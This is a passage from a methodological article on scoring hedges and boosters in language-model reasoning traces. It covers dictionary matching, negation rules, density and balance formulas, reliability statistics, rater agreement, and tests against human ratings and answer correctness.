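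Software doesn't always do this across lists. The documentation for *tokens_lookup*, a function in the R text-analysis package quanteda, describes two settings. With "key", the longer phrase takes priority only over entries in the same list, so "no doubt" would still count once as a hedge and once as a booster. With "dictionary", it takes priority across all lists. When two phrases overlap but neither contains the other, quanteda counts both. For example, if "almost certainly" is a hedge and "certainly true" is a booster, "almost certainly true" counts once as each.

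Even perfect matching doesn't show how a word is used in its sentence. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) tested a simple count of "wait", "but", "alternatively", "let me check" and similar expressions as a measure of uncertainty in reasoning traces. The count includes the "but" in "x is positive but less than 1", which doesn't express doubt. Scalena and colleagues avoid many such errors by counting a marker only if it is among the first three words of a sentence, where "but" and "wait" more often signal a change of mind. This rule works less well for "probably", which usually comes later in a sentence.

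*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* calls its count of words such as "may" and "could" an upper bound on hedging, because some uses express permission or ability. The count is an upper bound only for the listed words, since doubt expressed in other ways would add to the total. The paper also reports no evident reason why the permission and ability senses would be more common in the weaker arguments it examines. A fair comparison depends on whether these senses are equally common in both sets of texts, and sometimes they will not be, for instance when comparing mathematical proofs with medical answers.

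### Negation and quotation

"Not clearly" contains a booster but doesn't express certainty. The moral-judgment study therefore ignores a match if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" occurs among the three words before it. Invented sentences show where such a rule works and where it fails:

| Sentence | What the rule does | Is this right? |
|---|---|---|
| It is not at all clearly established. | Ignores "clearly" | Partly, since the doubt goes uncounted |
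| It is not, on the evidence so far, clearly wrong. | Counts "clearly" as a booster | No, "not" is too far away |
| No, it is clearly B. | Ignores "clearly" | No, "no" rejects an earlier idea |
| It might not be B. | Counts "might" as a hedge | Yes, "not" comes after it |

The third error could be common in reasoning traces, where models often correct themselves. A longer window would fix the second sentence but cause more errors like the third. If the program splits text at spaces, "isn't" is one word, so it also has to look for "n't" inside words, with either a straight or a curly apostrophe.

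Ignoring a negated booster avoids counting it as certainty, but doesn't record the doubt it expresses. In one of Chen's examples, the investor Ray Dalio said he could be relatively confident of some things "but never absolutely totally confident". Chen's word list counts "never", "absolutely" and an earlier "certain" as signs of certainty, so this cautious sentence scores three. Chen's program handles negation for positive and negative words, but not for words of certainty. The lists and rules of the moral-judgment study would score the sentence zero, which is better but still leaves out the doubt.

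One way to record negation is to add negated phrases to the list as separate entries. A discussion of quanteda on GitHub (2021) does this with "not good", so that "The good test was not good" contains one positive and one negative match. A hedge list could include "not sure" and "not clear", provided these phrases take priority over "sure" and "clear". This catches only the exact wording, so "not entirely clear" needs another entry.

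Chen also checked how often such problems arise. The word list flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain, but a language model classified 135 of them as hedged and 88 as neutral, 40.8% in total. The examples include negation and phrases in which a nearby word weakens the booster, such as "sort of clear" and "almost everything". The 40.8% is the rate at which the two automatic methods disagreed. The word list's error rate is unknown because no human readers labelled the sentences.

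The researchers in the moral-judgment study left quoted text in because quotations were rare in the short explanations and a manual inspection suggested that they made little difference. This is reasonable for one-paragraph explanations but less so for reasoning traces, which often repeat parts of the question. Deleting everything between quotation marks would help but would miss paraphrases.

### The formulas

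Let *H* be the number of hedges, *B* the number of boosters and *W* the number of words. Let *S* be the number of sentences and *S<sub>H</sub>* the number that contain at least one hedge.

**Hedge density** is the number of hedges per 100 words:

$$D = 100 \times \frac{H}{W}$$

This score gives every hedge the same weight and ignores boosters. "It is perhaps possibly B" would therefore count as twice as doubtful as "It is perhaps B", if not for the small difference in length.

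**Hedged-sentence share** is the share of sentences with a hedge:

$$P = \frac{S_H}{S}$$

When the score is the share of sentences that contain a hedge, a second hedge in the same sentence doesn't change it. This works well for redundant hedges such as "perhaps possibly". But a five-word sentence counts as much as a fifty-word one, and longer sentences have more chances to contain a hedge, so a model that writes them can seem less certain.

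**Net score** subtracts hedges from boosters and divides by length:

$$N = \frac{B-H}{W}$$

The moral-judgment study multiplies this by 100, and *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* uses it per token. In this formula, one booster cancels one hedge. A text with ten of each therefore scores zero, the same as a text with neither, although readers may find conflicting signals in the first and plain confidence in the second.

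**Balance** divides the same difference by the number of matches:

$$R = \frac{B-H}{B+H}$$

The score runs from −1 (only hedges) to +1 (only boosters) and ignores the length of the text. In a 1,000-word text with no boosters, one "perhaps" gives −1, and so do 50 hedges. If a text has no matches, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Replacing the missing score with zero would group texts that have no matches with texts that are evenly balanced between hedges and boosters, while dropping the texts with no matches would leave out the plainest writing.

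The code in quanteda's *test textstat polarity* applies this formula to positive and negative words. One of its five test texts has no matches and so no defined score, while a text with one positive word and a text with two both get +1. The same file tests an alternative, the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, with a small number *s* added to each:

$$L = \log\frac{B+s}{H+s}$$

*Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) proposes using such logarithms to place political texts on a left-right scale. With *s* = 0.5 and natural logarithms, one booster and no hedges gives 1.10, two boosters and no hedges gives 1.61, and no matches gives 0. The score therefore partly reflects the amount of evidence. But the researcher must choose *s*, which matters most when counts are small, and a text with no matches again scores the same as a balanced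 one.

**Weighted mean** averages the ratings of the phrases found. If phrase *k* has the rating *r<sub>k</sub>* and occurs *n<sub>k</sub>* times, the score is:

$$M = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Taking the mean assumes that the ratings hold in the new text and that nearby phrases don't change each other's meaning. Like the balance, the mean is undefined when nothing in the text matches the list, unless the builder sets a default value.

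### One trace, six scores

An invented trace on a chemistry question shows how far the formulas can disagree:

> The reaction is probably first order. Let me check the units. They match, so the rate constant must be 0.02. I might be wrong about the temperature, but the answer is clearly B.

It has 33 words and four sentences. "Probably" and "might" are hedges, and "must" and "clearly" are boosters. For the weighted mean, suppose readers rated these words from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (full confidence) and gave "probably" 0.70, "might" 0.40, "must" 0.90 and "clearly" 0.95.

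Counting "must" as a certainty word is debatable. It can express conviction, but here it marks a deduction, and "It must be raining" can sound less sure than "It is raining". The last column shows the scores without "must".

| Score | With "must" | Without "must" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Share of sentences with a hedge | 50% | 50% |
| Net score per word | 0 | −0.03 |
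| Balance | 0 | −0.33 |
| Logarithm of the ratio (*s* = 0.5) | 0 | −0.51 |
| Weighted mean | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The trace is neutral by its net score, heavily hedged by its hedge density and fairly confident by its weighted mean. A hedge density of 6.1 is high. In the moral-judgment study, which also included hedge counts for the traces of three reasoning models, QwQ-32B hedged most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words. Using the same correct word counts, someone could report the first row of the table to show that a model sounds doubtful or the last row to show that it sounds confident.

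The two columns also correspond to real lists. Both would match two hedges in this trace, but Chen's list includes "must" and would match two boosters, while the moral-judgment study's list omits it and would match one. A sentence splitter that breaks "0.02" at the decimal point would produce five sentences and lower the hedged share to 40%.

Researchers should therefore choose the formula before looking at the results and publish the four counts (hedges, boosters, words and sentences) for every text, along with the number of sentences that contain a hedge. Readers can then calculate all the unweighted scores themselves. None of the six scores counts signs of checking, such as "Let me check the units". The Hedge-to-Verify Ratio in *SELFDOUBT* (2026) is an exception among certainty scores because it counts them as well as hedges.

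### Dividing by length

A single word can dominate the score of a short text, so the moral-judgment study leaves out explanations of fewer than 20 words. Conversational Featurizer's *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) and Other Lexicons* cites a stricter recommendation of at least 100 words for LIWC. The study's explanations average about 91 words, so many of their individual scores are rough, although averages over thousands of them can still be precise.

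Some researchers divide by characters instead of words. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports hedges per 1,000 characters, which would be about 11 for the chemistry trace. It still controls for trace length when comparing right and wrong answers. This is sensible because hedging rates may differ between long and short traces even after the division.

Chen's study shows how an error in this step could create a spurious finding. The study scores interviews by month, and the score is meant to be a rate per 30,000 characters, roughly the length of one interview. But the printed formula divides all the matches in a month by the average length of that month's interviews instead of their total length. If every interview has 30,000 characters and ten emphatic words, a month with one interview scores 10 and a month with five scores 50, although the speaker's style hasn't changed.

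Negative words would increase fivefold as well. Emphatic and negative words would then rise and fall together simply because some months have more interviews. Chen found a correlation of 0.851 between them for Dalio, which dropped to 0.206 when a language model classified the sentences. Chen attributes the drop to the fact that word lists can't handle context. However, the language model's results were shares of sentences, which don't grow with the number of interviews. If Chen's program follows the printed formula, some of the drop may come from this difference in calculation. The 40.8% disagreement over individual sentences doesn't depend on the formula.

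### What the score found in moral judgments

The moral-judgment study calculated each explanation's net score per 100 words and subtracted the score of the same model's explanation for the original post. A positive difference means more assured wording.

| Change to the post | Change in net score per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Small edits that shouldn't matter, such as a remark about the weather | −0.025 to 0.000 |
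| Added sentences that make the narrator look guilty | −0.046 to −0.014 |
| Added sentences that make the narrator look innocent | +0.013 to +0.031 |
| Retelling in the first person without references to Reddit | +0.048 |
| Retelling in the third person | +0.082 |

Even the largest of these changes amounts to only one marker in about 1,200 words, or one in every 13 explanations, so nobody reading a single explanation would notice it. The irrelevant edits also moved the score by up to 0.025, more than the weakest effects of the added sentences. Only the larger changes are clearly distinguishable from the effects of irrelevant edits.

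The effect of retelling is also hard to attribute to the narrator's voice alone, because the models received differently worded instructions for each version. They changed their verdict in 24.3% of these cases, and an explanation for a different verdict may use different words. The paper's discussion says that first-person narration produces more hedged explanations, but its own figure of +0.048 indicates more confidence.

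With effects this small, the choice of words for the list can strongly affect the result. The researchers considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, and found that these words occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words, several times the largest effect in the table. They read 200 examples and found no real hedges among them. Most were judgments such as "Your reaction is reasonable". If these words had been counted, a modest shift in how often models make such judgments could have looked like a change in certainty.

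### Doubt that is settled and doubt that remains

All the formulas above ignore word order. A trace that begins with "Perhaps it is C" and ends with "Clearly it is B" can get the same score as one that makes these statements in the reverse order and so ends in doubt. The formulas also count "probably" and "might" in the chemistry trace as one hedge each. The units of a rate constant depend on the order of the reaction, so checking them supports "probably first order", but nothing in the trace settles the doubt about the temperature.

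Scoring each part of a trace separately recovers some of this information. The first two sentences of the chemistry trace have 11 words, one hedge and no boosters, for a net score of −9.1 per 100 words. The last two have 22 words, one hedge and two boosters, for a net score of +4.5. The trace shifts from doubt to assurance, which its overall score of zero doesn't show. A real study would need much longer parts, because one word can reverse the sign when the parts are this short.

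*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarizes a trace in more detail, using its average uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts, the slope of a straight line fitted to the values, and how closely the values follow that line. It calculates uncertainty from token probabilities, but the same summary would work for hedge rates in long traces. In the paper's example, which compares one correct and one incorrect trace, the incorrect trace had higher uncertainty in all three parts.

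The result depends on where researchers mark the start of the reasoning. The moral-judgment study looked for the first phrase in each trace that took a side. That phrase came within the first 15% of the text in only 8.9% of traces, but many traces began by summarising the post. When the researchers left out the summary and looked at the first third of the remaining analysis, the figure was 58.2%. Part of the increase comes from widening the window from 15% to a third, so we can't tell from the two figures how much difference leaving out the summary made.

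A late hedge also doesn't prove that the model is still undecided. Scalena and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how probable its answer was. They looked for the sentence that raised this probability the most, after which the answer usually stayed the same. Depending on the task, this point came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace for gpt-oss-20b and 13% to 23% of the way through for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

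They then compared how often sentences opened with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" before and after that point. The rates were largely similar, and no word shifted in the same direction in all three models. In these traces, "wait" near the end was therefore not a reliable sign that the answer might still change. They kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence, so the pattern may differ in others.

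Position also can't show what a hedge is about. The second half of the chemistry trace scores +4.5, although it contains the only unresolved doubt. To find that doubt, someone has to read the sentence about the temperature and check whether anything later resolves it.

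## Checking reliability and agreement with human readers

A word count is always the same for a given text and list, so a reliability check has to change one or the other. Researchers can score another trace for the same question, use half of the list, or use someone else's list. Anyone who borrows a list should run these checks again. Hunter and Grant found that almost all direct evaluations of LIWC came from its developers and supporters, and that even these used settings close to the one in which the program originated.

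### Repeated traces of the same question

Two traces for one question will usually get different scores. To find out how much this matters, a researcher can collect several traces for each of many questions and split the variance of the scores into two parts. One part, σ<sub>q</sub>², is the variance between questions. The other, σ<sub>t</sub>², is the variance among traces for the same question. If the researcher averages *m* traces per question, the reliability of that average is:

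$$R_m = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_t^2/m}$$

Suppose the variance of hedge density is 4 between questions and 12 among traces for the same question. A single trace then has a reliability of 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, and an average of eight traces has a reliability of 4/(4 + 12/8), or 0.73. The average would be a fair basis for claiming that the model sounds unsure about a particular question, but a single trace would be a poor one.

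### Halves of the list and rival lists

A split-half correlation shows whether the frequencies of the words on a list rise and fall together across traces. The researcher divides the hedges into two halves of about equal frequency, computes a hedge density from each half for every trace, and correlates the two sets of scores. Half a list gives a noisier score than the whole, so researchers usually adjust the correlation *r* upwards with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.46.

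A different split would give a somewhat different figure. Cronbach's alpha removes this dependence by using every word on the list separately. For *k* words, where σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of word *i* across traces and σ<sub>T</sub>² is the variance of the total, it is:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

If the words vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of their variances, and alpha is 0. The more the words rise and fall together, the closer alpha comes to 1.

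Rare words lower alpha even when every one of them is a good sign of doubt. In a hypothetical set of traces, half are doubtful, and the word list has twelve hedges, as the moral-judgment study's does. Each hedge appears in 10% of the doubtful traces, independently of the others, and never in the rest. The correlation between any two hedges is then only 0.05 and alpha is 0.40, even though a hedge always indicates doubt. If each hedge appeared in 60% of the doubtful traces, alpha would be 0.90. Alpha falls further because writers choose between synonyms, and someone who has just written "perhaps" has less need of "maybe".

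A low alpha is therefore no reason to remove words from the list, but it is a sign that scores for single traces are imprecise. In the example, 28% of the doubtful traces contain none of the twelve hedges, so the score cannot distinguish them from confident ones. Longer texts or a longer list would reduce this problem.

A high alpha can mislead too. If the researcher uses raw counts instead of rates, longer traces contain more of every word, and alpha rises because the traces differ in length.

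The strictest of these checks is to repeat the analysis with a rival word list. The researcher scores the same traces with both lists and computes the rank correlation between the scores, first with the full lists and then without the words they share, because shared words make the lists agree automatically. The researcher then compares the study's main result under each list. If model A hedges more than model B on one reasonable list and less on another, the result depends on the list and doesn't support a conclusion about which model hedges more. Leaving out one word at a time also shows whether a single common word, such as "may", produces the whole difference between the models.

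Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, provide partial evidence of how much a standard list can miss. They had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence and checked the English ones for the hedges in a 1998 book by Hyland. Only 67.5% contained at least one. Some of the rest were highly confident answers, which should contain no hedges, so the list probably missed doubt in some answers, but in fewer than a third.

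### Agreement between two raters

None of these checks involves a reader. To test whether the score matches how confident the texts sound to readers, people have to judge some of the texts, and their judgments also need a reliability check.

In an invented example, two raters mark 100 sentences as hedged or not hedged:

| | Rater B: hedged | Rater B: not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: hedged | 15 | 5 |
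| Rater A: not hedged | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 85 sentences. But most sentences have no hedge, so two people who marked sentences at random, at these same rates, would also agree often. Rater A marks 20% as hedged and rater B 25%. By chance, both would say "hedged" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of sentences and both would say "not hedged" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, which makes 65% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* goes beyond this chance agreement *p<sub>e</sub>*, as a share of the distance it could have gone:

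$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.57$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. When hedges are rare, kappa can be low even though the raters agree on nearly every sentence. For example, two raters might label 100 sentences, with both marking the same 2 as hedged, each marking 5 others that the other rater does not, and neither marking the remaining 88. Their raw agreement is 90%, but kappa is only 0.23. A study that reports only raw agreement would not show that the raters agreed on just 2 of the 12 sentences that at least one of them marked as hedged.

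In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) report that two of them sorted answers from five models into "hedged" (with phrases such as "I think"), "qualified" (with words such as "likely", but also plain statements) and "assertive" (with words such as "definitely"). Kappa was 0.498 on the 359 answers that both had sorted. They then re-read their preregistered definitions and scored the answers again, as their protocol allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0.

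The first kappa, 0.498, means that the raters achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The second means that they agreed on the label for all 359 answers. Two people on one project can therefore apply these definitions identically, but this doesn't show whether a newcomer could. The raters had already seen the answers, and they kept no record of how they settled disagreements. After revising or re-reading a rule, raters should score a fresh sample, and the study should report kappa from both before and after. If a score is meant to reflect how confident a text sounds to ordinary readers, the first kappa may be more informative.

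Perfect agreement also doesn't guarantee valid labels, as the same study found with another set of labels. Its two raters agreed closely on whether answers were correct, with a kappa of 0.853. But both marked 19 replies as wrong that only asked for missing information, which the rubric put in a separate category. Kappa can't detect errors that both raters make. Sadi and colleagues recoded 247 labels after an audit.

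Their certainty categories have a similar problem. "It is likely Paris" and "It is Paris" both count as qualified, but readers may interpret them quite differently. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers almost as often as on emphatic ones.

### How people rate certainty, and how widely they differ

Many studies have people rate sentences on a scale instead of sorting them into two or three classes. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, collected six-point ratings of scientific findings from news stories and research abstracts. Raters had an hour of training, and only those who agreed well with a reference set went on to further practice rounds and discussions. On the first 1,000 findings, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. This statistic, which is unrelated to Cronbach's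 alpha, corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, but it works for any number of raters and can count small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones. Pei and Jurgens compare their result with a kappa of 0.41 on a five-level scale in an earlier study of certainty in news, but they caution that the two statistics are only roughly comparable.

Selecting and training the raters probably accounts for some of the better agreement. This helps when building a classifier, but it makes the ratings a weaker guide to how confident the text sounds to the public.

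Their raters also judged which aspect of a finding was uncertain. Overall ratings were much lower when the uncertainty was about whether something is true or will happen, but only slightly lower when it was about a number or an extent. This is a good reason to count approximators such as "roughly" separately from words such as "possibly", because a count that treats them alike gives "approximately 250 people took part" far too much weight.

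People can interpret the same phrase very differently. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Terranova and colleagues measured vagueness directly by asking native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each of 80 answers per language. The average range in English was 39% to 61%, and average widths went from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi. Some raters' ranges for the same answer did not overlap, so the vagueness each rater allowed for does not fully explain their disagreement.

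These figures may understate the disagreement, because the researchers excluded raters who put the lower end of a very confident phrase below 40% or the upper end of a very doubtful one above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi raters and two of the ten Chinese raters. The rule excludes careless raters, but also anyone who sincerely understands the phrase in an unusual way.

Ratings also differed between languages. Japanese raters gave lower values to highly confident answers than other raters did, and Italian and Hindi raters gave higher values to the least confident ones. The model wrote separate wordings for each language, so the differences may come from the phrases as much as from the readers. In either case, an English list needs new weights when it is translated.

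Averages over many people are much steadier than individual readings. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, in which the average readings of 35 common expressions are spaced almost evenly from "impossible" to "definite". Each average has a 95% confidence interval, which is easy to mistake for the spread of individual ratings. If 400 people rate a phrase and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval extends only about 2 points either side of the average, but two people picked at random will often differ by 20 points. A certainty score can therefore aim to predict the average reader's rating, but not any particular reader's.

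### A mapping from phrases to confidence

Tao and colleagues used such averages to build an alternative to the word list. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 40,000 answers to 200 factual questions at five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer. The researchers drew 10,000 of these answers and had five online workers rate each one from 0 to 100.

For each level, they then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ratings from the workers who had followed the instructions most reliably, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that mean. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. They kept the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings and used each answer's average rating as its true value.

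If all the workers had rated like the reliable ones, and the ratings had followed a bell curve, about two thirds would have passed the filter. So a large share of workers gave quite different ratings, either because they were careless or because they understood the phrases differently, and the filter can't separate these two causes. It also drops answers that a model wrote as moderately confident but most people read as doubtful. The final set therefore contains phrases on which people roughly agree, and it can't show how often they disagree. It is also lopsided, with 988 answers at the moderate level, 64 at the high level and 11 refusals.

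The mapper is a small language model that reads a sentence and returns a number. The researchers trained one version on sentences labeled with the confidence level at which a model had written them, and another on human ratings of answers outside the final set. They compared both with GPT models acting as judges. In the table, the typical error is the root mean squared error, in points on the 100-point scale. The cost and time are estimates for scoring one set of answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

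| Method | Typical error | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 7 | near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| Mapper trained on the intended levels | 9 | near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a confidence score | 14 | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| GPT-5, with the decisiveness prompt of Yona and colleagues | 17 | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
| GPT-5-mini, asked directly | 14 | $0.11 | 578 seconds |
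| GPT-5-mini, with the decisiveness prompt | 20 | $0.67 | 551 seconds |

The time savings are large, and they matter for anyone who wants to score an agent's text while it works. The comparison of errors is less fair, because the better mapper was trained on the same crowd's ratings after the same filtering and had learned the crowd's conventions, such as scoring a refusal as 0. The filter also keeps the ratings at each level close together, so a mapper that merely recognises the level will do well. Neither advantage would help with a reasoning trace full of "wait" and "let me check".

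### What classifiers and model judges get wrong

Trained classifiers that separate certain from uncertain sentences date back at least to the 2010 competition described by Farkas and colleagues. Pei and Jurgens trained a model to predict how certain a sentence sounds on a scale, because counting hedges captured only part of this. The number of hedges in a finding had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings of how certain it sounded. The finding "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" sounds very unsure, but a hedge count misses this because the sentence contains no hedge from their list.

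The 0.55 depends on how they chose the sentences. In the first round, they made sure that half of the findings contained at least one hedge. When they trained a regression on hedge words and tested it on findings drawn at random, its correlation with human ratings was −0.02. They attribute this to the fact that so few findings contain a hedge. A regression on all words reached 0.44 on the same findings. Their best type of classifier, a language model already trained on scientific text, reached 0.57, which still leaves about two thirds of the variance in the ratings unexplained.

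A classifier also reflects the texts it was trained on. Dalal and colleagues applied one of Pei and Jurgens's models to if-then explanations by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which look little like findings from a research abstract. They added up the certainty scores of all the assumptions in an explanation, so the total partly reflects the number of assumptions and not just their tone. Averaging the scores would have avoided this.

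Terranova and colleagues compared three mappers using 560 rated answers. The simplest found the rated answers most similar in meaning to a new one and averaged their ratings. It was off by 7.5 points on average, compared with 15 for a fine-tuned classifier and 18 for a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With only a few hundred ratings, averaging the ratings of similar answers may work better than fine-tuning a model.

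A model judge needs only a prompt and no training data, but its scores depend heavily on that prompt. In the table above, changing the prompt moved GPT-5-mini's typical error from 14 points to 20. Prompts also contain conventions that people may not share. Under the prompt used by Yeh and colleagues, refusals score towards 0, except those that firmly point out missing information, which score towards 100. Tao and colleagues had their workers give every refusal a 0. The same sentence, such as "There isn't enough information to answer that", could therefore get opposite scores in the two studies.

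*MetaFaith* (2025) tested several combinations of judge and prompt on answers rewritten to include common hedging expressions, and found moderate agreement with people at best. The best combination, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a correlation of 0.665 with the average human rating of each expression. This probably overstates agreement a little, since it is the highest of several results. The paper then repeated the comparison on 800 longer texts with human ratings, and the same scoring method again did better than the alternatives. This second test is more relevant to reasoning traces, because their sentences affect one another.

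A judge's confidence rating may also be affected by whether the statement is correct. "The capital of Australia is probably Sydney" might get a lower score than "The capital of Australia is probably Canberra", though both express the same confidence. Yeh and colleagues' prompt forbids the use of outside knowledge. An easy way to check whether a judge follows this instruction is to compare its scores on pairs of sentences like these.

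Models seem to do better at finding hedges than at grading them. Liu and Cohan had a small Gemini model pick out the expression of uncertainty in each sentence. In 300 samples they checked by hand, its precision was 0.97 and its recall was 1.0. The task was fairly easy because they had told the models that wrote the text to use at most one such expression per sentence, and they discarded sentences with more. Still, a model could do what word lists do badly, such as telling the month of May from the hedge "may", and a simple formula could do the counting.

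### A test against human readers

A correlation with human ratings is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that the score correlates with another measure of the same thing. This is not enough alone, because hard problems tend to produce long traces with many hedges, so a score that measured only length could also correlate with how unsure the traces sound. Discriminant validity requires that the score correlate less with things it isn't supposed to measure. For a certainty score, these are mainly length, politeness, topic and difficulty.

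A study of moderate size can test both. The numbers below are one workable plan, and a pilot may show that they need changing:

1. **Draw 240 traces, each from a different question.** Use four subjects and three levels of difficulty, with 20 traces in each of the twelve combinations. Judge difficulty by how often other models fail the question, so that it doesn't depend on the traces under study.
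2. **Choose 15 of each 20 at random** and the other five for unusual scores, including traces with no match at all. The random 180 supply the main correlation. The other 60 are good for finding errors, but mixing them in could inflate the result, as the balanced sample of Pei and Jurgens suggests.
3. **Take one passage of 100 to 200 words from each trace,** at the beginning, middle or end in equal numbers, and compute the score for that passage. Few people will read a whole trace with care.
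4. **Get six ratings per passage.** With 36 raters, each reads 40 passages. They see neither the score nor the model's name, nor whether the answer was right. They rate from 0 to 100 how sure the writer sounds, and afterwards how likely they think the answer is to be correct.
5. **Have a separate group rate politeness,** so that one judgment doesn't colour the other.
6. **Collect seven more traces for 40 of the questions.** They need no human ratings and show how stable the score is across repeated traces.

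Six ratings per passage are usually enough for a reliable average. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six has a reliability of 0.8, while the average of two has only 0.57. With 180 passages, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.60. With 60 passages, the interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.67, which is too wide to tell a mediocre score from a good one.

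The analysis should first check that the score's correlation with rated certainty is clearly stronger, in absolute value, than its correlations with length, politeness and difficulty, and give a confidence interval for each difference. Topic has no natural order, so the comparable measure is the share of the score's variance that the four subjects account for.

Difficulty needs more care because traces on hard questions may really sound less sure, in which case a good score would also correlate with difficulty. Comparing passages of the same subject and difficulty shows whether the score still tracks readers' ratings. If the correlation falls from 0.50 overall to 0.05 within these groups, the score was mostly separating hard questions from easy ones.

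Unreliable measures also limit how high a correlation can go. On average, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{ratings}}}$$

If the score has a reliability of 0.5 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling on their correlation is 0.63. A correlation of 0.55 would be close to that ceiling, and it would be improved by scoring longer passages instead of looking for better words. The score's reliability must be measured for the passages themselves, so the split-half figure is more suitable here than the one from repeated traces.

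Editing the passages gives stronger evidence than a correlation between scores and ratings. The researcher takes 30 passages and makes three versions of each, one with the hedges removed, one with a polite opening and one padded with neutral sentences. Different people rate each version. Removing the hedges should move the ratings in the same direction as the score, while the other two edits should have little effect on either. Differences in subject or difficulty can't explain a change, because all versions of a passage share both.

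### Whether readers act on hedges

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on dialogues in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI (GPT-4.1) tries to pick it from 24 similar ones and place it. The person can't see what the AI has done. The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people, who judged each turn from the describer's position. They rated how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have picked the right piece, and said what they would do next. Each person saw one of five versions. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

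| What people saw | Sounded confident (0–100) | Seemed correct (0–100) | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 77.6 | 78% | 79% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 85.7 | 67.3 | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on some wrong moves | 58.5 | 56.1 | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 56.6 | 61.5 | 50% | 60% |
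| Original message, with the board visible | 83.3 | 53.7 | 30% | 65% |

In the third version, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them. Acceptance of those moves was 34%, compared with 59% among people who saw the same descriptions without hedges. Perceived confidence fell from 86.5 to 36.3. Readers therefore notice hedges and say they would act on them. Because they were judging recordings rather than solving a real puzzle, the result shows only what they intended to do.

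The table also supports treating expressed certainty as separate from perceived correctness. Describing the piece or showing the board made people doubt the move but barely changed their rating of the AI's confidence, which only the hedges lowered. Raters can evidently distinguish how sure the AI sounds from whether it is right, provided they are asked about both.

Hedges were less helpful when they were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge whenever the estimates were spread widely enough. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. People accepted right moves 49% of the time with a hedge and 87% without one. They accepted wrong moves 41% of the time with a hedge and 57% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. People perceived the doubt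 just as clearly as in the third version, but the hedges marked wrong moves less reliably, and overall people told right moves from wrong ones no better than those who saw the description alone.

Scoring one message at a time can miss the effect of hedges elsewhere in the conversation. Right moves carried no hedge and had the same description in the second and third versions, so a word count would score them the same. But people rated the AI's confidence on them at 88.6 in the second version and 77.9 in the third, apparently because hedges in other messages made these ones sound less sure.

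## Testing whether the score predicts correct answers

A certainty score can match human readers' judgments of confidence and still predict correct answers poorly. The studies that have tested this mostly find that hedged answers are wrong more often, but that the link is too weak to determine whether to trust a single answer.

### Hedges in full reasoning traces

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues correlated the share of hedged sentences in each complete reasoning trace with whether its answer was right. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were given 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam. An automatic grader marked the Omni-MATH answers. A human expert and another model, o3-mini, each graded the Humanity's Last Exam answers, and the researchers kept the roughly 94% on which the two agreed.

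| Model and benchmark | Right answers | Correlation | Variance explained | Rough AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 5.8% | 0.65 |
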